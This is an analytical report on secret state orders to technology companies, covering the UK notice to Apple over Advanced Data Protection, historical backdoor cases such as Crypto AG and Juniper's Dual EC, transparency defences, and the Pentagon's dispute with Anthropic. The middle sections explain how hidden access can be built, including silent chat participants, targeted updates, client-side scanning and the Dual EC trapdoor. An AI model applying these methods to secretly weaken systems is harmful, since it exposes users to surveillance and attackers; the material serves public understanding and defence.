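Secrecy also leaves the company as the only party outside government that can challenge an order, even one that affects millions of people. The company may prefer to comply, since a challenge costs money and compliance brings immunity. EPIC's *National Security Letters*, a page by an American privacy group, objects that gag orders frustrate the public's right to know about surveillance programmes.

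The Connecticut case from 2005 supports this objection. Four librarians had received a national security letter while Congress was debating whether to renew the law that authorized it. They won in the district court, but the gag stayed in force during the government's appeal, so they could not tell Congress about the letter. Congress renewed the law in March 2006, and the government stopped defending the gag a few weeks later.

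Time limits could address some of these objections. A draft rewrite of the American statute, published by the digital-rights group EFF (2019), would have limited the initial gag to 30 days. That may be too short for a terrorism investigation, but investigations eventually end. A change to a product can last as long as the government keeps renewing the notice, and section 255 sets no date after which a British company may tell its customers about it.

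## The British order to Apple and the fight over its secrecy

In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public authorities, confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. It has confirmed little else about the order. Newspapers, American officials and campaign groups have reported the date of the first notice, the customers it covered and the existence of a second one. Their accounts mostly agree, but nobody has published the text.

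### The leak and the American reaction

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple in January, demanding a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material. The Post reported that the demand had no known precedent in a major democracy. Its sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story.

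Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told two members of Congress on 25 February that she had not known about the order before the press reported it. She wrote that forcing Apple to create a backdoor would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. Two days later President Trump met the British prime minister and then told the Spectator magazine, "We told them you can't do this." The tribunal's judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), set out these statements in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* but took no position on whether the press reports were accurate.

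### What Advanced Data Protection encrypts

Apple's online storage service, iCloud, already used end-to-end encryption for some sensitive data, such as saved passwords and health records. Advanced Data Protection, which Apple launched in December 2022, let customers extend that encryption from 14 categories of data to 23. Email, contacts and calendars were not included because they have to work with other companies' software.

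When a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple deletes its copies of her encryption keys from its servers. If she then loses her devices, Apple cannot recover her files, so she needs a recovery key she has saved or the help of a contact she has chosen. This is a good reason to make the setting optional.

Advanced Data Protection also affects messages. Apple's iMessage service uses end-to-end encryption by default and, as TechRadar notes, still does in Britain. But a standard iCloud backup contains either the messages themselves or a copy of the key that protects them in iCloud. This gives Apple a way to read messages that it could not read in transit, and Advanced Data Protection removes that access.

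### Why Apple withdrew the feature

The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to produce readable data, which Advanced Data Protection is designed to prevent. To keep the feature and obey the notice, Apple would have needed hidden access to customers' files while telling customers that nobody else could read them.

Apple instead stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025. It could not turn the feature off for existing users because it did not have their keys. Those users would have a period to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep using iCloud, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. When a customer turns the feature off, her device sends the keys back to Apple.

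The withdrawal gives investigators much the same access as a backdoor would, but customers know about it. Apple says that it holds the keys under standard protection, so someone who wants more privacy can back up her phone to her own computer. If Apple had built a backdoor, she would have gone on believing that Apple couldn't read her backups.

Apple could therefore withdraw the feature and still say that it had "never built a backdoor or master key", a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings over Apple*. But British customers lost the extra protection against anyone who broke into Apple's systems.

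The withdrawal probably did not satisfy the first notice. The Washington Post had reported that the demand also covered customers in other countries, where Apple continued to offer the feature.

### The attempt to keep the lawsuit secret

Apple challenged the notice at the tribunal in early 2025. On 28 February the Home Office asked for the "bare details" of the case to be concealed, meaning the existence of the claim, its subject and the names of the parties. The judges agreed temporarily, so that the government could make its argument without first revealing those details.

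On 5 March the Home Office also asked the tribunal to leave the coming hearing off the public list, even though the listing would name nobody. Apple objected the next day. Singh and Johnson refused the request, writing that an entirely secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step". The tribunal then announced a hearing for 14 March on its website, with a case number and the judges' names.

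By then the Financial Times had reported Apple's challenge, and journalists could guess what the anonymous hearing was about. The BBC and nine other media organisations wrote to argue for openness, as did the news agency PA Media, three campaign groups and five members of Congress. The judges still heard the case in private, because letting any of them attend would have revealed what the government was trying to protect.

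On 7 April the tribunal named Apple and the Home Office and disclosed that the case concerned capability notices. The legal test had favoured the government, because judges must accept a minister's assessment of a risk to national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed. Apple did not dispute the underlying facts in the government's evidence, which came from Lucy Montgomery-Pott, head of the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit. The judges nevertheless found that publishing the bare details would do no harm, and put their detailed reasons in a private judgment.

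Privacy International and Liberty, another British campaign group, had filed a separate claim with two individuals the day before the March hearing. In July the tribunal planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026, which would rely on the assumed facts so that as much of it as possible could be held in public. The tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join either case.

### The American announcement and the second notice

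On 20 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the British government was looking for a way out of its dispute with the Trump administration. It quoted an official who thought the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that Britain had agreed to "drop its mandate" for a backdoor that would have exposed Americans' encrypted data. Her post did not make clear whether Britain had also given up its demand for non-Americans' data.

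On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The order covered only British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that any order existed.

Shortly afterwards the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change in circumstances", without having decided whether the first notice was lawful. This fits reports that the government had replaced that notice, since a ruling on it would then have had little practical effect.

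If the new notice covers only British users, Apple may already be able to do most of what it requires, because the company holds the encryption keys for British customers on standard protection. The notice's main effect could then be to stop Apple from reintroducing Advanced Data Protection in Britain. Although its legal form is an order to maintain a capability, in practice it would largely be an order not to make a change.

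Apple filed its second claim in July 2026. Liberty (2026) announced it on 4 August, after the tribunal had notified the campaign groups.

### Why the government neither confirms nor denies

The policy of neither confirming nor denying works only if the government gives the same answer every time. Suppose journalists ask whether it has served notices on ten companies. If it truthfully denies nine and declines to comment on the tenth, it has effectively confirmed the tenth. It therefore has to decline to comment on all ten, including the nine that received no notice.

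English courts do not have to defer to the policy automatically. In 2014, the Court of Appeal held that the government must justify using it in litigation. The same year, a High Court judge stopped the Metropolitan Police from relying on it for two undercover officers whose roles were already public.

In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who decides disputes over freedom-of-information requests, ruled that the Home Office did not have to say whether it held information about Apple's reported notice. According to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Home Office could rely on an exemption for information about security bodies. That exemption does not require proof that disclosure would cause harm, so the government had an easier task than in Apple's second claim, where the tribunal asked for such proof.

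### Three hearings on one day

The tribunal heard the dispute on 17 September 2026. The central question was whether it would damage national security to confirm that there was a notice and to reveal what any notice required. The judges were Lady Carmichael (the tribunal's president), Mr Justice Chamberlain and Mr Justice Johnson.

All the parties and the public could attend the open part of the hearing. The tribunal excluded the campaign groups from the private part, where Apple could discuss material it was not free to share with them. It excluded Apple and the campaign groups from the closed part, where the government could present material too sensitive to show even to Apple.

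Jason Beer, a barrister the tribunal had appointed as its own counsel, argued in the interests of any absent party. This gave the government's secret evidence some scrutiny, but it was a limited substitute for having the parties present. Apple's lawyers, for example, could not answer claims about Apple's business that they never heard.

The government relied on Montgomery-Pott's statement from the 2025 case, which predated Gabbard's announcement and the reports of the second notice. The statement remains private, but Carmichael and colleagues explain that it described the harm she expected if the existence, substance or parties of the case became public. It also addressed a Times report that had cited Home Office sources as confirming the order. The government said that leak investigations had not found the source.

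### Why the tribunal rejected the policy in this case

The tribunal gave its decision, cited as 2026 UKIPTrib 9, on 19 November. It held that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. Stanciuc reported that they also said a person could find out by asking Google's chatbot.

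The government's conduct further weakened its case. The judges found that officials had briefed the Times and the Financial Times, and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised this. The finding of authorisation was an inference, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides. The government had not given the judges any details of its leak investigations that might have suggested otherwise. The public judgment does not identify who gave permission.

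This reasoning leaves the general policy in place. Apple won this point because the order was widely known and the government had been inconsistent about it. A company whose notice never reaches the press has a much weaker argument, and an unauthorised leak would not show that the government had abandoned its own position.

The ruling allows the parties to confirm that the notice exists but not to publish its contents. The judges accepted that releasing all the material would damage national security, but said some details might be safe to disclose and that they will decide which ones later. They also issued private and closed judgments with details that the tribunal's rules bar them from publishing.

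### What Apple could tell Washington

The government had also departed from its policy by letting Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson described this arrangement in their letter to the tribunal. They wrote that Apple had also asked to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress, but Britain had forbidden it.

Members of Congress had already asked the tribunal in March 2025 to let American companies discuss such notices with them. Singh and Johnson replied that they had no power to grant the request and that it was a matter for the Home Secretary.

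The restriction is hard to justify as a way to keep the notice's existence secret, since the US executive could hear about the notice. The Home Secretary might have trusted the executive more than Congress to protect the details. But Congress writes the American laws on data requests from Britain, and the restriction kept its members from hearing Apple's full account of how a British order might affect their constituents.

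### Apple's arguments and the government's reply

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The campaign groups had a hearing scheduled for December 2026, but the parties agreed that the date was no longer practical and now expect one in the first half of 2027.

Apple's challenge has five grounds, and the judges think they can decide the first two entirely in public. One of those two is whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom. Under the Act, a notice can require a company to act abroad, which helps the government. Apple could answer that this permits technical work abroad in support of British surveillance, but does not let the Home Secretary prepare for interception in another country. Even a notice limited to British users could raise this question, since their data may be on foreign servers.

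The other question is whether the Home Secretary can use a notice to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins this argument, Britain might still be able to make it produce data it can already decrypt, but not make it design its encryption so that it can comply with future warrants. The argument is difficult for Apple because the 2018 regulations expressly allow a notice to cover the removal of encryption where reasonably practicable. Apple could reasonably reply that removal is impracticable when the product is designed so that Apple does not have the key.

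In public, the Home Office has mostly defended the power in general. It says it does not want blanket access and that investigators must obtain authorisation for each account, according to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*. This is consistent with reports of a "blanket capability", because Apple could build a way to read every account that investigators then use for only a few.

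The Home Office also accepts that companies should be free to improve security, but it objects to "unilateral moves" that prevent investigations into terrorism or serious child abuse, according to The Independent's *Home Office loses bid to keep Apple legal challenge private*. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson said Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years, as quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. That history explains why the government wants to keep its access, but it does not establish that the Act allows ministers to insist on access when a company introduces stronger encryption.

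### The human-rights argument and *Podchasov v. Russia*

The campaign groups also argue that the rules on capability notices are unlawful and unnecessary. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. Any state interference with them must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to its purpose.

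The most helpful precedent for opponents of the notice is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, had ordered Telegram to supply information, including encryption keys, that would let it decode the messages of six phone numbers whose users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not comply without creating a backdoor, because those users had used its optional "secret chats", which have end-to-end encryption. A Moscow court fined the company, and another later ordered internet providers to block the app.

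Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the FSB's order in the Russian courts and lost. The FSB had not named him as a suspect, but he argued that a means of decrypting those six people's messages would also expose his.

The European Court found that Russia had violated Article 8 in three ways. Russian law required services like Telegram to keep the content of everyone's messages for six months and records of their communications for a year. It gave the security services direct access to stored data without adequate safeguards against abuse. It also required services to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, which the court considered disproportionate because this could force them to weaken encryption for all users. The judges thought the authorities should look for other ways to investigate, and noted that encryption protects people from hackers and identity thieves as well as from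 the state.

British courts and tribunals must take the ruling into account but do not always have to follow it. The government can argue that its system is largely different from Russia's, because Britain requires a Judicial Commissioner's approval and a separate authorisation to obtain data. These safeguards address the court's concerns about access, but they do not strengthen the encryption for customers who are not under investigation.

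A better reply for the government is that Apple can comply without secretly breaking end-to-end encryption, by withdrawing an optional feature and leaving customers with the standard protection that millions of people already use. The tribunal would then have to decide whether preventing a company from offering stronger encryption is as serious as making it weaken encryption already in use. *Podchasov* does not directly settle this, because Russia demanded the means to decrypt an existing service. But the court's concern in that case for other users' security also applies to British customers who want Advanced Data Protection and cannot have it.

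### How the order became public

If the press reports are right, both notices leaked within about a month. Official confirmation came 21 months after the first leak, and only after the government had opposed confirmation in court. The ban covered disclosure by Apple and its staff, but the early disclosures seem to have come from people in or close to the British and American governments.

The product change gave the public separate evidence, because customers in Britain could see that they had lost a security feature that Apple still offered elsewhere. Apple could not tell them whether a notice was the reason. If Apple had instead secretly kept copies of the keys, British customers would have seen the same setting on their phones and had no reason to suspect that it no longer protected them.

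## How hidden changes to products have come to light

A hidden means of access usually leaves the product looking the same to its users, unlike Apple's withdrawal of a feature. The best-known cases stayed secret for between a few days and half a century. They came to light mostly through insiders, leaks and technical faults, and seldom through outsiders testing the product.

### Four ways to add access

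The simplest method is for the company to keep a key. The engineers who design the encryption and the small team that guards the stored keys have to take part, but most other staff need not know. In the basic arrangement, shown in lecture slides from UC San Diego, the sender's device encrypts the message key twice, once for the recipient and once for the authorities, who need a warrant to use their copy. In 1993, the US government promoted a version of this for telephones called the Clipper chip.

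A customer can sometimes find out whether a company has kept a key to her files by pretending to have lost her devices and forgotten her password. If the company can still restore her files, it can also read them. The cryptographer Matthew Green calls this the "mud puddle test". It works only on companies that are open about their access, because a company that kept a key secretly would refuse to restore the files.

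A messaging company can instead add a silent participant to a conversation. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, each phone gets the other participants' public keys from the company's directory and encrypts messages to those keys. If the company adds an investigator's key, the phones will also encrypt a copy for the investigator. The staff who run the directory have to add the key, and the app's developers have to suppress the notice that someone has joined. Signal and WhatsApp let two users compare a code derived from their keys, which could reveal the extra key unless the company has also altered that display.

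Sending one user a different update involves more people. Someone has to write the altered version, someone has to sign it, and someone has to make the delivery system send it to the right phone. The file on that phone then differs from everyone else's, but to notice this, the user would have to extract the program and compare it with another person's copy, which few people know how to do.

The company can also scan content on the device before the app encrypts it. The software compares photos or messages with a list and reports matches. The developers of the app or operating system have to build the scanner, though they may not know what is on the list. Experts can find the scanner because it is on every customer's phone. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for known images of child abuse. Within two weeks a developer had extracted the matching program from an existing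 version of the iPhone's software, and others had produced pairs of different images that it treated as the same. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The list is much harder to inspect because it usually contains only numerical fingerprints, which do not reveal the images. A state could therefore add other material to the list without users noticing, even if they knew about the scanner.

### Five cases compared

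The last column of the table shows whether a state legally compelled the company to make the change.

| Case | Who ordered or made the change | Who knew | How long it stayed secret | What exposed it | State compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | American and German intelligence, as owners | Some managers and directors; Swiss intelligence from 1993 | About 50 years | A leaked intelligence history | None: the agencies owned the company |
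| Yahoo's email scanner | A US agency, by classified directive | The chief executive, lawyers and some engineers | Weeks from the security team, about 17 months from the public | The security team, then former employees | Reported |
| Juniper's firewalls | Juniper's engineers in 2008, intruders in 2012 | Unknown | Seven years for the design, three for the intruders' change | An internal code review | Suspected |
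| Vodafone Greece | Unknown intruders | Nobody at Vodafone, as far as is known | About seven months from Vodafone, 18 from the public | Failed text messages | None shown |
| India's app order | The telecoms ministry | Officials and phone makers | Three days | A press leak | Proved |

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. American intelligence used the company from the 1950s by agreement with its Swedish owner. In 1970, American intelligence and West Germany's foreign intelligence service bought it together. Crypto AG exported some machines with encryption weak enough for the agencies to break, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

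In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police who the company's owners were and that it deliberately weakened machines meant for export. The police turned to the army's signals office, which obtained a suitable machine from a neighbouring country only in 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits did not match its manual.

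The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe manipulated machines, while the rest had heard rumours. The police could trace the owners no further than a foundation in Liechtenstein. Swiss foreign intelligence had known the owners' identity since the previous autumn, but told the police it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company. According to GPDel, the intelligence service wanted to break the weak machines' encryption itself.

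In February 2020 journalists published extracts from the American agencies' history of the Crypto AG operation. By then the allegation had been in the press for more than 25 years, and the company had kept selling machines. The case shows how long a weakness can survive despite a whistleblower and a technical examination. It is less useful for understanding compulsion orders, because the agencies owned the company and did not have to force a change on unwilling managers.

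### Yahoo's email scanner

Yahoo's lawyers received a classified directive in 2015, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016). Chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose a legal challenge. They had the company's email engineers write a program to search all incoming mail for a particular string of characters and store the matches for the government to collect.

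They did not tell the security team, which found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had put it there. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned in June. He reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Yahoo apparently left the scanner out of its transparency report. The public did not learn of the scanner until October 2016, so even employees angry enough to leave kept it out of the press for more than a year.

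The report relied on three unnamed people, two of them former employees. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that people were questioning its accuracy, and Yahoo called it misleading. News outlets updated their stories as conflicting accounts appeared, including Tom's Guide's *Yahoo Spied On User Emails for US Government*. The New York Times' sources described a modified version of Yahoo's existing filter for spam and child-abuse images, while Motherboard's described a separate, badly written hidden program. In these accounts, Yahoo scanned email for the government, but how the scanner worked remains uncertain.

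### The random numbers in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold firewalls that also encrypted traffic between a customer's offices. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict. From October 2008, the firewalls produced these numbers with Dual EC, a generator designed by the National Security Agency (NSA).

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point sQ and takes its next secret number from the point sP. Normally nobody can work out sP from sQ, but someone who picked the points so that P = dQ knows d and can multiply sQ by d to get sP.

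Juniper's version omitted only two bytes of the coordinate from each output, so an attacker who knew d had 65,536 possibilities to try. A single output could then reveal all the later ones, including numbers used to make encryption keys. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson had publicly pointed out this danger in 2007.

Juniper said in 2013 that its firewalls were safe because it had chosen its own Q and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran, because two parts of the program shared a counter. The 2008 release had also lengthened a number that the firewall sends openly from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed enough of Dual EC's output for an eavesdropper to predict the rest if they knew d, the secret number that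 matched Juniper's Q. The researchers could not establish whether anyone had planned this or whether anyone knew d.

In 2012 intruders changed Juniper's source code, replacing Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator, with a value of their own. The output looked just as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change. Juniper discovered the unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it in December 2015. Its first fix restored the old Q and left Dual EC in place.

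The suspicion of state pressure concerns Juniper's original choice of Dual EC. Juniper told a researcher in 2016 that it had added the generator because of a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters report quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (2020). SecurityWeek reported that Juniper later told members of Congress the same but did not name the customer. Bloomberg's 2021 account, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, cites former employees who said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC. If they are right, the government used its position as a customer to get Dual EC into Juniper's products and did not need a compulsion order.

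Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that it does not insert backdoors and had followed a federal standard that other large companies also used. It blamed the intrusion on a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". Bloomberg's sources linked the 2012 change to a Chinese group, but according to CyberScoop, nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible.

### Vodafone Greece and the Indian app

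The intruders at Vodafone Greece used software for lawful wiretaps that Ericsson had supplied with the company's telephone exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the system for managing and recording wiretaps. From about August 2004, the intruders' hidden software switched on wiretaps and sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid phones. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers and about 100 other people.

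In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone removed it quickly, which may have warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. The government told the public about it in February 2006. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence and issued a warrant for a former US embassy official, but no court has established who was behind the operation.

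The Indian case is the only one of the five with a proven order to alter a product. On 28 November 2025 the telecoms ministry privately told phone makers to install Sanchar Saathi, a state app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones, on every new phone within 90 days and to prevent users from disabling it. Reuters revealed the order on 1 December, and the ministry withdrew it on 3 December after protests from opposition politicians and privacy groups. The order could not have stayed secret for long, because buyers would have seen the app on their phones. Still, the leak suggests that secrecy is hard to maintain when a government sends the same unpopular demand to several competing companies.

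### Why the cases give no success rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often a hidden change stays hidden, because they include only the changes that were discovered. Five discoveries could come from six attempts or from six hundred. The time each change took to discover is also misleading, because the cases leave out weaknesses that have not been found yet, such as one added in 2015 that researchers might not find until 2040.

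The cases do show that a change can stay hidden for a very long time. Another example, from the UC San Diego slides, is GEA-1, a cipher designed in 1998 to protect data on early mobile networks. Its designers had instructions to make it exportable under the rules of the time. In 2021 researchers found that breaking its 64-bit key took about as much work as breaking a 40-bit key. They suspected that the designers had weakened the cipher on purpose to satisfy the export rules. If so, a deliberate weakness went unnoticed for 23 years in a product that many millions of people used.

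None of the five is a proven case of a company secretly weakening its product under a legal order. Such orders may be rare, but we would also expect to find no proven cases if companies complied and the secrecy laws worked, so we can infer little from the absence of proof.

At Yahoo and Vodafone, people who had not been told about the program noticed its effects. Juniper's own staff found the intruders' code when they reviewed the software. But the Swiss signals office examined one of Crypto AG's machines and could not determine whether it had been rigged, and the laboratory that certified Juniper's firewalls did not notice that the second random number generator never ran.

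### Technical checks and what they miss

Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a program matches its published source code. Developers write source code in a form people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that runs on a phone. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because the compiler records details such as the time and the folder used. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the source and check whether the result is identical to the company's file. Signal offers reproducible builds for its Android app.

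The comparison will reveal a secret change the company made to the finished file, but it will miss a weakness in the source code because the files will still match. Juniper's shared counter would have passed this test. Checkoway and colleagues admit that several experienced researchers failed to spot it in the code, even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug.

A public log of software releases is meant to expose updates targeted at particular users. The company records a fingerprint of every version in a log that it can add to but not edit. Each new state of the log depends on all the earlier entries, so outsiders who have kept a copy will notice if an entry disappears. In the strictest design, a phone refuses any update that is not in the log. The company could still make a special version for one suspect, but it would have to list that version publicly. Google has published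 such a log for the system software of its Pixel phones since 2021, but users have to check their phones against it themselves.

These logs record that a version exists but not what it does. A company could put dormant code into the version that everyone receives, then switch it on from its servers for one suspect's account. It might also show that suspect a false copy of the log, so the people who monitor the log have to compare the copies they see.

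Key transparency records the public keys of a messaging service's users in a log that their phones can check. WhatsApp and Apple both introduced versions of it in 2023. If the company attaches an investigator's key to a user's account, her phone can find a key in the log that none of her devices created. This makes it much harder for the company to secretly add an investigator to her conversations. It does not help if the company alters the app to skip the check or to copy messages before encrypting them.

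Governments and large customers sometimes inspect products themselves. From 2010, engineers at a centre in Banbury examined the source code of Huawei's network equipment. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials supervised it. The engineers found many ordinary security flaws, but in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it still could not be confident that British networks were running the inspected code, because Huawei's builds were not reliably reproducible. Inspection therefore works best together with reproducible builds and a release log. Even combined, these checks cover only software that reaches the customer or inspector, so they would not reveal a program on a company's own servers, such as Yahoo's scanner or a hosted AI model.

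### The dispute over security costs

Governments argue that companies took on a public duty when they began to encrypt everyone's communications. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Reuters in a report carried by Fortune that email providers' power to encrypt everything brings "added responsibility" to do some of the work that intelligence agencies used to do. Most computer-security researchers reply that no one has found a way to give the authorities access without also helping criminals and foreign spies.

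The best-known version of this reply is *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen specialists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography. They made three technical objections. First, many systems now delete each key soon after use so that an intruder cannot read old messages, and a duty to preserve access would reverse this. Second, access systems make software more complicated, and so more prone to mistakes. Third, a store of keys that opens everyone's messages would attract the most capable attackers. They also asked how a company could serve many countries if each one demanded its own access.

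The Juniper case shows a further danger. Intruders could give themselves a new key by replacing the point Q, so they did not have to steal the existing one. Checkoway and colleagues argue that taking over an existing means of access like this is far easier than building one from nothing, and much less likely to attract attention. Their argument holds even if nobody intended Dual EC to give the authorities access to Juniper's firewalls.

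In a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could silently add the authorities to a suspect's chat or call. They compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines. The method would need no store of keys and would leave the encryption as it was, and the company would have to act separately for each target.

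Critics called this the "ghost proposal". In May 2019, 47 companies, campaign groups and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, published an open letter against it. They objected that users rely on an app to tell them truthfully who is in a conversation. To hide the extra participant, the company would have to change software that all its customers use, and a hacker or another government might exploit the change. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

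The proposal avoids the worst risk described in *Keys Under Doormats*, because no single stolen key would expose years of old messages. But the critics are right that every user would have to run an app that could be used to deceive them. Key transparency has also made the proposal harder to carry out than it was in 2018, because the company would now have to defeat the log as well as suppress a notice.

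The critics gained a stronger example in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had broken into American telephone companies and reached the systems they use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about these court orders, stolen many customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mainly in government and politics. A list of wiretap targets can show a foreign state which of its spies the FBI has discovered.

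The hackers seem to have entered through poorly secured network equipment, and there is no public evidence that the wiretap systems let them in. They could have stolen call records even without those systems. Defenders of lawful access can therefore fairly blame the carriers' weak security. That defence holds only if other companies would do better, but in 2023 another group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials.

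In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA, the wiretap law for carriers, also requires them to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The commission withdrew the ruling in November 2025, after a change of leadership.

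## Which powers reach the developers of frontier AI

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a Korean War statute to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms. In June the US Commerce Department used export-control law to block foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Both disputes became public within days. A secret order would more likely rest on the surveillance laws, whose definitions are broad enough to cover many AI services.

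### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon accepted a usage policy that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to agree. He warned that the government would otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act.

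The Pentagon's best argument was that, in a democracy, Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide what the military may do, and a supplier's contract should not overrule them. But Anthropic had not refused to work with the military. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) explains that Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans, and he thought current AI systems were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. A buyer who dislikes such terms can normally go to another supplier, but Hegseth needed a law to force Anthropic to drop them.

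### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Act, which dates from 1950, lets the president do three things to promote the national defence:

- put the government's order ahead of a company's other orders, so that Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon first when its servers were full;
- make a company accept and perform a contract it would have turned down, if he finds it capable of the work;
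- allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary, for example by reserving part of Anthropic's computing capacity for the military.

The government regularly uses the priority power to buy equipment and software. The other two powers are largely untested. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has seldom used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relies on Baker's research to assess Hegseth's threat.

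President Biden had already used the Act's information-gathering powers, in Title VII, to order AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump later rescinded that order, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. However, a reporting requirement leaves a company in control of its product, which an order under Title I might not do.

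Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so a company would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Title I has no general secrecy requirement, but a company doing classified work may have to keep an order secret under other rules.

The Act needs regular renewal. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

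The final law very probably kept the extension, because the Energy Department was still announcing new funding under the Act in October (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap law that would run into late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026). Unless Congress includes the Act in that law or renews it separately, the Title I powers will lapse after 11 December.

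### New terms or a new model

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon could make. It could demand the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions, or it could demand that Anthropic train the restrictions out of the model.

If an order changed only the terms, the government could argue that it was asking for the same product, with the same weights and abilities. The allocation power also lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy is part of the service, and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without one. The Commerce Department's regulations give this reply some support. They let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of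 the allocation power arguably favours the government.

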